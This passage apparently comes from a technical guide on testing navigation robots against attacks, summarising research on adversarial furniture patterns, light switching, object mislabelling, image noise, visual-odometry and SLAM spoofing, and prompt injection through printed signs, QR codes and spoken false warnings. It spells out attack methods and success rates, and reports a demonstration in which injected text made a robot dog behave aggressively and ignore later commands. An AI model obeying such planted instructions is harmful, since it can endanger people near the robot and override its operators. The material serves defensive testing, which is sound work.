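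The test program moved the robot along the correct route to the object before letting it choose, so the percentages apply only to robots that have already reached that point. HAMT had also trained in these buildings, and the researchers didn't test the attack in unfamiliar buildings.

### Why stopping is easier than steering

An attack can stop the robot by changing one decision, at the moment when the object looks largest, but steering the robot requires changing several decisions in a row, some of them after the object has gone out of view, while the instruction still directs the robot elsewhere. If the attack succeeded at each decision 76% of the time, it would complete a route of four moves and a STOP only 25% of the time.

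For the attack to succeed, the robot also has to stop in the right place. In R2R it passed the attacker's destination in 38% of runs but ended there in only 22%. In RxR the figures were 79% and 20%, and the attack that only stops the robot also worked much less well than in R2R. Yang and colleagues suspect that route length is the cause. HAMT learned from RxR that trips take about ten steps, and the attack was meant to make it stop after four to six. A tester whose robot usually makes long trips should therefore put the object near the end of a typical route as well as near the start, because it may work in only one of those places.

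Large objects worked better, especially sofas and tables. With a 90-degree camera, a sofa 2 m wide and 80 cm high fills 40% of the image only from about 1 m away, so the attacker needs a big piece of furniture right beside the route. Mentioning the object in the instruction made no measurable difference, so a user can't avoid the attack by leaving the sofa out of the directions.

An attacker who used more computation could do somewhat better than the table suggests. On about half of the test cases, doubling the computation raised the rate at which the robot reached the attacker's destination from 19% to 27%. The standard amount takes only about 40 minutes per object on one graphics processor.

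Nobody has shown that the attack works on a real sofa, and the researchers leave the question open. Even without the attack, HAMT's success rate in R2R was lower in the rendered rooms (70%) than in photographs of the same rooms (76%). The attacker would have to scan the building and print the pattern on a fabric cover, and the colours would have to survive the printer and the lighting. A real robot may also have a single forward camera and see the sofa for a few seconds from changing angles, whereas HAMT gets a full panorama at a fixed spot.

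An attacker who controls a robot's training can also use an ordinary-looking object to stop it, as He and colleagues did with a yoga ball.

### Constant and switched room lights

*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*, the source of the figures on room brightness in the previous section, assumes an attacker who controls one light for the whole scene. The robots, SPOC and FLaRe, move through simulated homes in small steps instead of along a graph. The attacker doesn't need the model weights, but has to know the robot's position, heading and destination.

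In the constant version, the program tries a slightly brighter and a slightly darker light, runs the whole trip under each, and gives each trip a score:

$$J = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \frac{t}{T}\, \lVert p_t - G \rVert$$

Here $p_t$ is the robot's position at step $t$, $G$ is its goal and $T$ is the number of steps. Distance from the goal is weighted more heavily late in the trip, when the robot has less chance to recover. The program usually moves towards the brightness with the higher score and repeats this until a trip fails or the program runs out of rounds.

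The switched version starts from the brightness found this way. At every step the program works out what the robot would do with the light on and with it off, and flips the switch if that would turn the robot further away from its goal. The table shows attack success rates in per cent, counting only trips that succeeded in normal light.

| Robot and task | One random brightness | Computed brightness | Computed brightness, one switch | Many switches at random times | Many switches at computed times |
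|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPOC, find an object | 23 | 60 | 63 | 86 | 96 |
| SPOC, visit every room | 24 | 52 | 61 | 70 | 71 |
| FLaRe, find an object | 12 | 47 | 48 | 48 | 53 |
| FLaRe, fetch an object | 17 | 69 | 84 | 74 | 94 |
| FLaRe, visit every room | 15 | 57 | 69 | 70 | 75 |

The table leaves out SPOC's fetching task. The rates for that task, 75, 87.5 and 100%, are all multiples of one eighth, so they may come from as few as eight trips.

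Switching the light at random times worked almost as well as switching it at computed times in most rows of the results table. This is the paper's most worrying result for someone defending a building, because flicking a switch requires no knowledge of the robot. But the random switching seems to have kept the computed brightness, and there was no limit on how often the program could switch the light. People in the room would notice frequent switching.

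The column for computed brightness is weak evidence because the program keeps trying until a trip fails, so its result is the worst of several attempts. If one random brightness makes 23% of SPOC's trips fail, and each attempt is independent, then four random attempts would make 65% of trips fail at least once, more than the search achieved. Attempts are probably not independent, but the paper needed to compare the search with several random attempts per trip, not just one. An attacker in a real building also can't make the robot repeat the same trip under different lighting until it fails.

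Chance probably also accounts for some of the failures. Judging by the paper's percentages, SPOC's object search succeeded on between 99 and 106 of 200 trips in normal light, depending on the experiment, so the robot seems to behave somewhat differently on identical trips. Some trips that failed under the attack might also have failed on a second run in normal light, and the paper doesn't report how many.

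Ordinary changes in light had milder effects in tests. In *LCLA* (2026), a navigation system's success rate in one test room fell from 62.5% to 53.8% in very low light with one image encoder and from 77.1% to 64.6% with another, while moderately low or high light changed it by less than six percentage points. In *NavTrust* (2026), low light changed the success rate of one agent, VLFM, by a couple of points at most. Degraded images harmed agents that use only colour images more than agents that also use depth. *FlowDec* (2026) reports that brightness changes and lights-out had minimal impact on VLN models, and attributes this to the variety of lighting in their training data. These results suggest that sensitivity to light depends heavily on the robot, so testers should measure it on their own robot instead of relying on figures from others.

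### Objects that get the wrong name

Some robots handle instructions in separate stages. A vision-language model first attaches image features to each cell of a map. A language model then picks out the objects named in an instruction, and the robot compares those names with the features. It drives to the best match, or searches further if it finds none. Xie, He and colleagues (2025) attack this matching stage in *Disrupting Vision-Language Model-Driven Navigation Services via Adversarial Object Fusion*. In one example, the vision-language model recognised a chair with a confidence of 0.44 before the attack and a table with a confidence of 0.81 afterwards.

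Unlike with the restyled sofa, the robot still follows its instruction, but with a false map. When told to go to the chair, it may search the building for another one, and when told to go to the table, it may drive to the chair. The researchers designed the attack to have little effect when the instruction names neither object.

The attack first locates the object in many images of the room and combines the results into one set of 3D points. It then changes the points' colours by at most 32 of 255 levels and draws the object from each view. It chooses colours that move the model's image features closer to those of a real table and to the word "table". One further term in the objective keeps the object's colours and shape close to the original, and another keeps the labels of its surroundings unchanged. Without this background term, the pattern also disturbed those labels.

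A pattern that helps the attack in one view may weaken it in another, so the program gives more weight to views in which the object is large and the detector is confident. It also discards an update from one view if that update spoils the result in the previous view. This is probably why the pattern worked from viewpoints that the program hadn't used, while two attacks computed image by image failed from those viewpoints.

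Xie and colleagues tested four navigation systems (VLMaps, CoW, CLIP-Fields and ORION) in scanned buildings, with 20 scenes per system and dataset, 10 objects per scene and 10 instructions per object. When an instruction named several objects in sequence, attacking the first did the most damage, because the robot then started the rest of its trip from the wrong place. A tester with time for only a few objects should choose those that users name first.

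In the black-box version, the attacker computes the pattern on a similar system. The pattern transferred fairly well between versions of the same model, losing at most 25% of its effect. Between navigation systems built on different models, the effect fell considerably, to about what older attacks achieved with full access. Knowing which model the robot uses therefore helps the attacker a good deal, but the attack still has some effect without that knowledge.

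The researchers tested the pattern in simulation, without printing or painting it, by replacing the object's colour and depth data and having the system rebuild its map. Shearing the image or adding noise weakened the pattern's effect more than changing its brightness did. A manufacturer can check the matching stage the same way on recorded camera data, without building an object. If the system mistakes a chair for a table in this test, the next step is to test a real chair with a printed cover.

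### Noise on every camera image

*AdvNav* has the highest success rates against agents that follow instructions on the graph, but it is a digital perturbation. Like the attack by Ying and colleagues, it adds a single pattern to every camera image. Its pattern is smooth and cloudy, somewhat like haze or dust on the lens.

The attacker doesn't need the weights, but must see the probability the model gives to each possible move. These probabilities guide the search even when the robot still takes the right route:

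$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \big(z_t^{\text{wrong}} - z_t^{\text{right}}\big)$$

Here $z_t^{\text{right}}$ is the probability of the correct move at step $t$, and $z_t^{\text{wrong}}$ is the probability of the most likely wrong move. As $R$ rises, the robot comes closer to a mistake. Once the robot leaves its route, the program switches to a score based on how far from the goal the robot ends and how inefficient its path was. In each round the program tries ten patterns, adds the best one to the noise found so far if it helps, and makes new patterns from the two best. An attack took 6.8 rounds on average, or nearly 70 runs of the same trip.

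Most of the full method's advantage over random search came from the probabilities. In a smaller test on HAMT, random search made 23% of trips fail, a search guided only by the robot's path made 31% fail, and the full method made 48% fail. An attacker who can only watch the robot would therefore cause a failure rate closer to 31% than to the published headline figures.

Those figures are 49.70% for HAMT, over 2,349 instructions. For MapGPT, an agent that asks a large vision-language model to choose each move, they are 65.96% with Qwen3-VL and 87.30% with GPT-4V, a model from 2023, over 165 instructions each. The rates count only trips that succeeded without the attack, and the GPT-4V percentages are consistent with 63 to 76 such trips, depending on the experiment. The doubt about the room lights applies here too, because some of these trips would probably have failed on a second attempt without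 any noise.

Much simpler changes to the image also worked against MapGPT. Random noise with a tuned strength made 59% of trips fail with Qwen3-VL and 77% with GPT-4V, and a plain change of brightness made 49% and 55% fail. A black patch over part of the image had little effect on MapGPT (18% and 27%) but made 39% of HAMT's trips fail. Fog was also one of the worst conditions for the VLN models in *FlowDec*, where none of the conditions were optimised, so a good part of *AdvNav*'s effect may come from the haze itself. For an operator, a greasy lens is therefore a more likely cause of failure than an attacker, and it is cheaper to fix.

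### What each attacker has to control

The success rates of these attacks come from different robots and tasks and were calculated in different ways, so ranking the attacks by success rate would be misleading. It is easier to compare what an attacker needs to carry out each one.

| Attack | What the attacker must change | What the attacker must know or see |
|---|---|---|
| Restyled furniture (Yang and colleagues) | The colours of one large object on the route | Model weights, a 3D model of the building, sample instructions and routes |
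| Room lights (*Shedding Light on VLN Robustness*) | The brightness of the whole space | The robot's position, heading and goal, and many repeats of the trip |
| Renamed object (Xie and colleagues) | The appearance of one object that users name | The vision-language model or a similar one, and images of the room with depth data |
| Noise on the images (*AdvNav*) | Every camera image | The probability of each move, and many repeats of the trip |

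An ordinary visitor can interfere only with the lights, and only by flicking a switch. An operator can test the effect in an afternoon by having the robot make ten different trips, each twice in normal light, once with the lights dimmed, once with them off, and once while somebody switches them on and off every few seconds. The normal runs show how often the robot fails without interference. If the results differ between the two normal runs, the operator needs more runs of each kind before blaming the lights.

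To test a restyled object, the operator can repeat the earlier poster test with fabric covers on the largest piece of furniture on a busy route, and give the robot several instructions that lead past it. The log should record whether the robot arrived, where it stopped and which way it turned. Computing a pattern is worthwhile mainly if the robot runs on a model that anyone can download. The manufacturer is better placed to run the noise test because it has the images and the probabilities, and it can use the result to compare successive versions of the model.

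## Testing robots that read text in their surroundings

In environmental prompt injection, a written sign can mislead a model that sees everything correctly, unlike a printed pattern, which works by making the model see something wrongly. The attack matters for robots in which a language model helps choose the next move.

### Why a model that reads a sign may obey it

Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, describe a vision-language model as follows:

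$$y = f_l\big(f_v(I),\, f_t(p)\big)$$

Here $p$ is the operator's written instruction and $I$ is the camera image. The functions $f_t$ and $f_v$ turn both into numbers of the same kind, and the language model $f_l$ produces the answer $y$ from the combined result. The words on a sign are part of the image, and nothing in this design makes $f_l$ treat them only as a description of the scene. Language models can't reliably tell data from instructions, which *Breaking Planner Integrity Boundary* (2026) identifies as the weakness behind such attacks.

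Other robots use separate software to recognise text and add it to a list of observations, which a language model receives along with the task. In *When Prompts Control Robots* (2026), the researchers skipped the recognition step and wrote the attack text straight into this list. They describe their success rates as an upper bound, because the robot first has to read a real sign:

$$P(\text{success}) = P(\text{read}) \times P(\text{obeyed} \mid \text{read})$$

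A model trained to ignore all signs would miss instructions it should follow. A hospital cart should turn back at a notice that a corridor is closed for cleaning, and Burbano and colleagues mention driverless cars that struggled with people directing traffic. The model has to judge whether a written instruction makes sense in its situation, and it usually can't check who put the sign up.

### Searching for the wording and the colours

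A sign that simply gives an order often fails. In one test by Burbano and colleagues, a driving system that used GPT-4o, a model from 2024, correctly decided to wait for pedestrians although a sign told it to go. When the researchers changed only the colours of the same sign, the system decided to go. They therefore wrote a program that searches for the best wording and colours together:

$$\max_{\pi} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbb{1}\big[f(p,\, g(I_i, \pi)) = y_i\big]$$

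The variable $\pi$ is one choice of wording and colours, and $g$ pastes the resulting sign into image $I_i$. The sum counts the images for which the model $f$ gives the attacker's answer $y_i$. One sign has to work in many images, just as Athalye and colleagues' turtle had to work from many angles, so the attacker doesn't need to know exactly what the robot will see.

The program prompts another language model for short commands, tests each one in plain, high-contrast colours, and feeds the results back to improve the next suggestion. This produces a list of about ten phrases. The program then samples random combinations of phrase and colours, keeps those that fooled the target model in the most images, and samples more often from similar combinations in the next round.

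The attacker sees only the model's answers, but can query it many times and knows the task and the system prompt (the manufacturer's standing instructions to the model). "Black-box" therefore describes this attacker better than "none", the label used in the review by Gong and colleagues. In a further test, access to the weights of an openly available model brought essentially no improvement, so a tester without the weights probably misses little.

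Burbano and colleagues tried the signs on three systems. A drone in an emergency had to choose between an empty roof and a crowded one, and the sign was on the crowded roof. DriveLM, a driving system that uses a model to answer questions about six camera images, had to choose a car's next action. CloudTrack, which finds a described object from the air, had to pick out a police car, and the attacker labelled an ordinary car as a police car. The table gives the percentage of answers that matched the attacker's choice. InternVL is InternVL2.5 8B, a small model that anyone can download.

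| Task and model | New images, no sign | Images used in the search, with sign | New images, with sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landing, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 72.8 | 71.4 |
| Landing, InternVL | 21.9 | 66.4 | 52.2 |
| Tracking, GPT-4o | 0.0 | 92.0 | 91.0 |
| Tracking, InternVL | 15.0 | 92.5 | 66.5 |
| Driving, GPT-4o | 2.1 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Driving, InternVL | 33.1 | 54.7 | 51.3 |

In a third of the new driving scenes, InternVL gave the answer the attacker wanted even without a sign, so adding the sign raised that share by only about 18 percentage points. GPT-4o was easier to mislead on new images, which the researchers attribute to its better text recognition.

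The tracking sign contained a false statement rather than an instruction, and the model treated the statement as true. A delivery robot that finds rooms by their nameplates can be misled in the same way if someone swaps two nameplates.

Wording mattered more than colour. In the landing task with GPT-4o, a poor phrase in optimised colours worked in 6% of cases, the phrases from the list in plain colours in 26%, and the full method in 73%. In the tracking task with GPT-4o, plain colours worked in 87% of cases. A tester without the search program can therefore learn a good deal from black text on white paper, but if a single phrase fails, that is only weak evidence that the robot resists such attacks.

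### Printed signs in front of a robotic vehicle

For a physical test, the same researchers put a second small robotic vehicle in front of the first, so that the correct command was to stop. They taped a printed sign to the obstacle or placed it to one side, and photographed the scene under different lighting and from different positions. GPT-4o wrongly output a command to go in 4% of cases without a sign, 88% with the sign on the obstacle and 93% with the sign beside it. For InternVL, the corresponding rates were 17%, 54% and 42%.

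These figures describe the model's decisions on photographs, not collision rates. The comparison used no signs at all, but a blank sheet or a sheet of unrelated text would have shown how much of the effect came from the message. GPT-4o's explanations suggest that the message mattered. In one case it wrote that the vehicle could hit something if it moved forward, then told it to proceed because the sign suggested this was safe.

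An experiment with a simulated drone gives better evidence about movement. Without a sign, the drone always landed on the clear roof. When the researchers hung a sign on the dangerous, debris-covered roof, the drone went there in 92% of runs, even though its view of the sign kept changing during the flight. A wheeled robot with an independent laser-based stop would probably not hit the obstacle in the vehicle experiment.

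Burbano and colleagues tested no defences, but they suggest filters for text in the images or the model's output, further training, and certified defences like those used against patches. They doubt that authorisation checks or ignoring all text would work in public places, where a robot may have to follow a stranger's sign.

### An attacker who never queries the robot

Ling, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Physical Prompt Injection Attacks on Large Vision–Language Models*, assume an attacker who can't question the robot and doesn't know what its user has asked for. The attacker knows only public facts, such as the name the system answers to. Their method, PPIA, focuses on making its text easy to read and placing it where the model is likely to attend to it.

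A language model writes about 100 candidate texts, each containing the system's name and an order. The program pastes each text onto a picture of an ordinary object, such as a paper bag, and places the object in images of the surroundings at random positions, sizes and angles. An openly available vision-language model then tries to read it. The score of a text is:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\frac{1}{K} \sum_{j=1}^{K} \sum_{b} \log p_j\big(x^*_b \mid x_{1:b-1}\big)$$

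Here $K$ is the number of images, $x^*_b$ is the correct piece of text at position $b$, and $x_{1:b-1}$ is what the model has read so far. A low score means the model gives the correct text a high probability. The attacker prints the text with the lowest score. Of the 100 candidates, the ones that were easier to read generally worked better.

The program chooses where to put the sign by running CLIP, an openly available image model, on a series of camera frames and averaging how strongly each part of the view influences CLIP's summary of the image. It picks the region with the highest average among those a person can reach and may legally use. In one physical comparison, the same sign worked 87% of the time in the best place and 70% in the worst of three, so even a poorly placed sign usually worked.

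The name an order is addressed to may matter more. The researchers told four models that their name was Nova and showed them images containing an order. All four obeyed when the order addressed Nova, and none did when it addressed someone else. When the order contained no name, ChatGPT and Claude obeyed, while Gemini and Doubao did not. This was a small demonstration, but giving the model an internal name that doesn't appear on the robot or in its manual may be a useful defence.

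The table shows the percentage of navigation trials in which the attack worked. Ling and colleagues count a trial as a success if the word the attacker wanted appears in the model's output.

| Model | Outdoor simulator | Indoor simulator | Ground vehicle |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 98 | 90 | 95 |
| GPT-4o mini | 95 | 96 | not tested |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 98 | 93 | 92 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 98 | 86 | 98 |
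| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 31 | 29 | not tested |
| Gemini 1 Pro (latest) | 98 | 98 | not tested |
| Gemini 1 Pro 002 | 98 | 98 | 98 |
| Gemini 1 Flash | 98 | 96 | 98 |
| Llama 3.2 11B | 44 | 79 | not tested |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 73 | 71 | 80 |

Ling and colleagues suspect that Claude 3.5 Haiku did best because it is worse at reading text in images. If so, its resistance is not evidence of good judgement and would disappear with a better image encoder.

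The vehicle sent its images to a server, where the model chose among six outputs, including turning left, stopping and declaring the task complete. An attacker who gets the model to declare the task complete ends the trip early, and the operator's records may then list the trip as successful.

The headline figures for the vehicle are probably close to the best case. Llama 3.2 90B scored 80% in the table, but 55 to 62% in the separate lighting tests and 5% when the text was on a screen. On rough grass, where the camera shook, the six models obeyed the text in 25 to 55% of trials. Darkness made little difference to most of the models.

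### How close the robot has to come

The attack works much more often when the sign looks larger. In the outdoor simulator, GPT-4o followed the text in 92% of trials when the object carrying it filled 13% of the image, and in 8% when it filled 3%. The size test seems to have used question answering rather than navigation, because the rates at 13% match the same models' question-answering results and not their navigation results.

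The formula for apparent size turns these shares into distances. For a lens that sees an angle $\varphi$ both across and up and down, a sheet of area $A$ facing the camera fills a share $s$ of the image at the distance

$$d = \frac{1}{2\tan(\varphi/2)} \sqrt{\frac{A}{s}}$$

With a 90-degree lens, the tangent is 1, which gives the distances below.

| Share of the image | GPT-4o obeys, outdoor simulator | GPT-4o obeys, indoor simulator | Distance for an A4 sheet | Distance for an A0 poster |
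|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13% | 92% | 98% | 0.35 m | 1.39 m |
| 9% | 92% | 98% | 0.42 m | 1.67 m |
| 5% | 84% | 73% | 0.56 m | 2.24 m |
| 3% | 8% | 38% | 0.72 m | 2.89 m |

An A4 sheet fills at least 5% of the view only within about 0.56 m. A robot driving towards it at 0.5 m/s covers that distance in about a second and may query its model once or not at all in that time. A 60-degree lens increases every distance by 73%, so the sheet fills 5% of the view from 0.97 m. An A0 poster, with 16 times the area, fills the same share from four times as far away. The attack needs a larger sign on other models than on GPT-4o. When the sign filled 5% of the view in the outdoor simulator, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never followed it, and Gemini 1 Pro 002 followed it in 22% of trials.

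However, the vehicle trials don't fit this calculation. GPT-4o still obeyed in 82% of trials at 3 m and 36% at 5 m. To fill 5% of a 90-degree view at 3 m, a sign needs an area of 1.8 m², and the objects in the trials included a paper bag and a book. The vehicle's camera probably had a narrower lens or took sharper pictures than the simulator. The share of the image is only a stand-in for the height of the letters in pixels:

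$$\text{letter height in pixels} = \frac{H\,h}{2d \tan(\varphi/2)}$$

With a 90-degree lens, letters 5 cm high at a distance of 3 m are 4 pixels high in an image of 480 lines, which is hardly legible, and 18 pixels high in an image of 2,160 lines. Testers should calculate the height of the letters from the resolution of the image that reaches the model, because the software may shrink the camera's pictures first.

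The viewing angle also limits where a sign can work. Ling and colleagues call the attack highly robust to changes of viewpoint, and their vehicle results support this up to 45 degrees from face-on, where the models followed the sign in 53 to 82% of trials. At 60 degrees the rate was 3 to 31%. A robot driving along a corridor with a 90-degree forward-facing camera sees the side walls only at angles of more than 45 degrees, so a poster flat on a side wall is a poor attack. A sign on a door at the end of the corridor or on a bag on the floor is a better one. A robot with side cameras can see the wall poster face-on.

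### Newer models, a flyer and a QR code

CHAI and PPIA tested only models released in 2024 or earlier, so their success rates can't be applied to a robot bought in 2026. Demonstrations from 2026 show that such attacks still work, but they don't include success rates.

Antipov (2026), in *Взлом? Не, просто поговорили — и робопес Unitree напал на человека*, reports on a demonstration at the security conference Black Hat USA 2026. A team called BT6 made a Unitree Go2 robot dog behave aggressively without changing its firmware or breaking into its controller. The robot used two robotics models, Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 2.0, and the team reached them through the robot's ordinary microphone and camera.

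In one experiment, phrases spoken near the robot became part of the model's context and made it choose more aggressive behaviour. In another, the team showed the camera a QR code containing an instruction to approach a person and jump, and the robot's behaviour changed noticeably. A passing guard can't tell by eye what a QR code contains, so limiting the attacker to "nothing a guard would remove" gives weaker protection here than it does with readable signs.

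BT6 also describes cases in which the robot ignored, delayed or reinterpreted later commands because of what it had heard or seen earlier. Testers should therefore give the robot a normal command after it has passed the sign and check that it obeys. The team found a command in the Go2's firmware that switches off obstacle avoidance. On any robot, the operator should list every action the model can call and make sure that none of them switches off obstacle avoidance, because a misled model could otherwise do so.

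iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* describes a demonstration by the security company VicOne at a Taiwanese conference in 2026. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture at a picture of a smiling woman and a fighting gesture at a picture of a boxer. When they held a printed flyer with large, bold words about combat in front of the smiling woman, the dog switched to the fighting gesture. The flyer changed a gesture rather than a route. It also obstructed the picture, so a test with a blank flyer would have helped show whether the words caused the switch.

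Good results on other safety tests are weak evidence that a robot will resist misleading signs. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026) reports 99.5% jailbreak resistance for Google's Gemini 4 Argon. In a jailbreak, someone tries to make a model do what its rules forbid. Following a sign to the wrong floor breaks none of those rules, so a delivery robot's model can pass a jailbreak test and still follow the sign.

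### False warnings that keep a robot stopped

An attacker can also stop a robot with a false warning. Steinberg and Gal (2026) tested this with sound instead of signs in *Semantic Denial of Service in LLM-controlled robots*. Some robots transcribe what their microphone picks up and pass the text to the language model, so an attacker could hide a cheap loudspeaker behind a shelf and play false warnings. They tested newer models than those in the sign experiments: Gemini-3-Flash, GPT-5-Nano, InternVL3.5-38B and Qwen3-VL-32B.

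The two researchers simulated a home robot and wrote short false warnings directly into its transcript. At each decision, the model controlling the robot received a picture of a room, the task and the transcript, and chose one of 25 actions, such as driving somewhere, stopping or alerting a person. Without a false warning, the models stopped in fewer than 0.5% of cases. A single warning from the six most effective stopped them in 38 to 74% of cases, depending on the model. Repeating the same warning three times stopped them in 29 to 80% of cases, but three different warnings stopped them in 79 to 98%.

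Steinberg and Gal think the models treat different warnings as independent evidence of one emergency, which is sensible if the warnings come from different sources, but they didn't examine the models' internals to confirm this. The models also seemed to check warnings against the camera image. Warnings of an overheating motor, which a camera can't confirm or rule out, stopped them about 11% of the time across all conditions, compared with about 2% for warnings of a spill on the floor or a child nearby.

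Safety training does not seem to cause the stopping, at least in Qwen3-VL. A version with its safety training largely removed stopped 14.5% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the normal version. Switching to a less cautious model is therefore unlikely to help.

Changing the robot's standing instructions helped only partly. With instructions to trust the audio, the five most effective warnings stopped the robot in 68% of cases, averaged over the models. With instructions to treat all audio as unreliable, the average fell to 12%. But Qwen3-VL then spent 88% of its decisions under attack acknowledging the warning instead of working, and all four models lost more than 93% of their response to genuine hazards. A test that counts only complete stops would rate this instruction as a success despite both problems.

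The experiment did not use a physical robot, real loudspeakers or written warnings. A robot may also drive past a sign, whereas a loudspeaker can keep playing. The attack is still worth testing on any robot that listens, because the attacker needs no knowledge of the model and a warning contains no suspicious command for a filter to detect.

### Tests with harmless signs

Before putting up any sign, the operator should list the written instructions the robot is supposed to follow, such as official closure notices. Otherwise nobody can tell whether a robot that turned back at a sign made a mistake.

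The operator next measures how far away the robot can read. They hang up a sheet with a few unrelated words, park the robot at 1 m intervals from 1 to 5 m away, and ask the model to read it. Repeating this at 45 and 60 degrees shows which walls could hold text the robot can read. If the robot can't read an A4 sheet beyond half a metre, the test should use the largest poster that would go unnoticed in the building.

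For the main test, the operator prints three sheets of that size: a blank one, one with ordinary text such as a lunch menu, and one asking the robot to do something harmless that conflicts with its task, such as waiting. The operator hangs each sheet in turn where the robot approaches it head-on, then runs the same trips past it with several user instructions. If the robot behaves differently with the request than with the menu, it is obeying the text. If the menu also causes delays, reading distracts the model. The operator tries several wordings of the request, with and without the robot's name, and records the model's answer separately from the robot's movement, because the planner may reject a bad command or the robot may recover at the next decision.

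If the robot finds rooms by their nameplates, the operator swaps two nameplates for one trip and checks whether the robot detects the conflict with its map. If the robot responds to speech, a colleague plays two different false warnings through a loudspeaker while the operator measures the time lost, including pauses and needless calls for help. The same session should include a staged hazard, such as a colleague calling out that someone has fallen in the robot's path, to check that the robot still stops. If the model runs on a supplier's server, the operator needs to repeat these tests after every model update, since an update may change what the robot can read and which instructions it follows.

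## Testing the robot's estimate of its own position

A robot with a correct map and a good planner can still enter the wrong office if its estimate of its own position is wrong. The planner computes every route from that position, so if the estimate is 2 m off, the robot makes each turn 2 m too early or too late.

### How small errors add up

Suppose the robot's estimate of its heading is wrong by a constant 1 degree while it drives straight across a large hall. After a distance $L$, it is off course by

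$$e = L \sin\theta$$

A heading error of $\theta = 1°$ puts the robot 17 cm off course after 10 m and 1.7 m after 100 m. In a corridor the laser scanner would keep the robot off the wall, but in an open hall the scanner may detect nothing nearby that it could use to correct the error.

Many robots with cameras estimate their movement by visual odometry. The software infers how the camera moved from the shift of visible points between successive images, then adds up these movements. Each error stays in the sum, and heading errors do the most harm because they also change the direction of every later movement in the estimate. If the heading error grows by 0.02 degrees per metre, the robot is 1.7 m off course after 100 m and 7 m off after 200 m.

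Errors in random directions partly cancel out. A random error of 1 cm per image typically adds up to about 10 cm after 100 images, while an error of 1 cm that always points the same way adds up to 1 m. An attacker therefore does best by causing small errors in one direction, none of which looks suspicious on its own.

Visual odometry also drifts without an attacker, especially between plain or repetitive walls. D'Angelo, Corrado and colleagues (2026), in *Not Losing Your Way*, built a drone that drops markers or marks the wall when its camera picks up too little detail to track its position. In a corridor, this cut the position error by about 35%. A tester should therefore measure drift in the plainest corridor before trying any attack there.

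### A printed patch in view of the camera

In 2022, Nemcovsky, Jacoby and colleagues, in *Physical Passive Patch Adversarial Attacks on Visual Odometry Systems*, computed a patch that makes these errors add up. They looked for one pattern $P$ that works on many routes:

$$\max_P \; \sum_i \Big\| \, q\Big(\prod_t \hat\delta_{i,t}(P)\Big) - q\Big(\prod_t \delta_{i,t}\Big) \Big\|$$

Here $\delta_{i,t}$ is the camera's true movement between two images on route $i$, and $\hat\delta_{i,t}(P)$ is the movement the network estimates with the patch in view. The product chains the movements together, and $q$ extracts the final position. The program thus maximises the distance between the camera's true final position and the network's estimate of it. On routes the program hadn't used, the patch worked best when the program also counted the error over shorter stretches, including stretches that began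 partway along a route.

The simulated data came from 100 flights of about 10 m past a building with a 30 m square patch on its side, like a large advertisement. For the real data, the researchers flew a small drone towards a screen in an indoor arena 48 times, for about 1.6 m each time. The table gives the position error as a share of the distance travelled. The figures without a patch are calculated from the ratios in the paper.

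| Test on routes not used to compute the patch | Patch's average share of the image | Error without patch | Error with patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated flights, 10 m | 22% | 26% | 61% |
| Simulated flights, smaller patch | 10% | 26% | 48% |
| Simulated flights, smallest patch | 7.5% | 26% | 31% |
| Real flights, 1.6 m | 9% | 15% | 19% |
| Simulated flights steered by the estimate, 45 m | varies | 63% | 71% |

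In the simulated flights, random patterns and scrambled versions of the patch did not increase the error, so the computed pattern mattered. The results on real data are much weaker. The patch raised the error from about 23 cm to 30 cm, and the researchers inserted it into the recorded images by software. They did not test a printed copy, which would have measured 1.92 by 1.24 m, larger than two A0 sheets.

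The last row matters most for navigation, because in that test the drone steered by its own wrong estimate. But the estimate was already about 28 m off after 45 m without the patch. That left little room for an attack to make it worse, so the experiment can't show what the patch would do to a system that works. The "unseen" routes also led past the same building, so the results don't cover a patch hung somewhere else.

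Two years later, Chen, Wang and colleagues attacked visual mapping with an inconspicuous patch on the road (*Adversary is on the Road*). *Kaleidoscopic Background Attack* (2025) describes a patterned disc that disrupts newer networks for estimating camera position, including in physical tests. Those networks estimate position from images of an object taken from several sides, which is a different task from following a corridor.

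### Moving pictures

A video can make a stationary robot estimate that it is moving. In *Evaluating the End-to-End Impact of False Localization Attacks*, Ebine, Nomoto and colleagues (2025) projected slowly moving black-and-white patterns in front of a fixed camera. They ran the camera's images through ORB-SLAM3, a widely used program that builds a map from images while locating the camera in it (a task called SLAM). Within 30 seconds, the estimated position moved by 124 to 252 m, depending on the pattern, the lighting and the distance to the screen.

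The screen was only 0.8 to 1.3 m from the camera. In a simulated version of the test, the most textured pattern shifted the position estimate by 81 m when the screen filled 54% of the view. When the screen filled 46%, the estimate shifted by 13 m and the program lost track partway through. The video needs to fill about half the view, probably because the program otherwise finds enough fixed points around it.

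The researchers also simulated a drone that used this estimate to fly towards a 9 by 12 m screen. The drone sank about 70 m, although its planned height was 3 m, so the simulation evidently had no floor. A real drone would have crashed. A wheeled robot can easily check the estimate against its wheel counters, which register no movement while it stands still. The risk is greatest for robots that rely on the camera alone.

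### Making two places look alike

SLAM programs correct drift by loop closure. When the current view closely resembles an older one, the program treats the robot as having returned to the same place and adjusts the whole map so that the two positions coincide. A false loop closure is worse than ordinary drift because it can shift the robot's estimated position a long way in one step and distort the map for later trips.

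*Rethinking Sensor Spoofing Attacks against Robotic Vehicles* (2022) describes an attack that placed small patches and objects with many sharp corners at a T-junction and on a straight road. The program ORB-SLAM2 found 34 matching points between the two views, which was enough for it to move its estimate of the vehicle's position from the junction to the straight road.

Xu, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Controllable Spoofing Attacks on Visual SLAM in Robotic Vehicles*, reduced the number of objects the attacker needs. The attacker films the robot's route, for example with a phone. Software then searches the film for pairs of places that already look almost alike and computes where to add stickers, objects or projected light. The attacker must know the route and which mapping program the robot uses, but needs no access to the robot. The researchers also tried the method on a physical robot.

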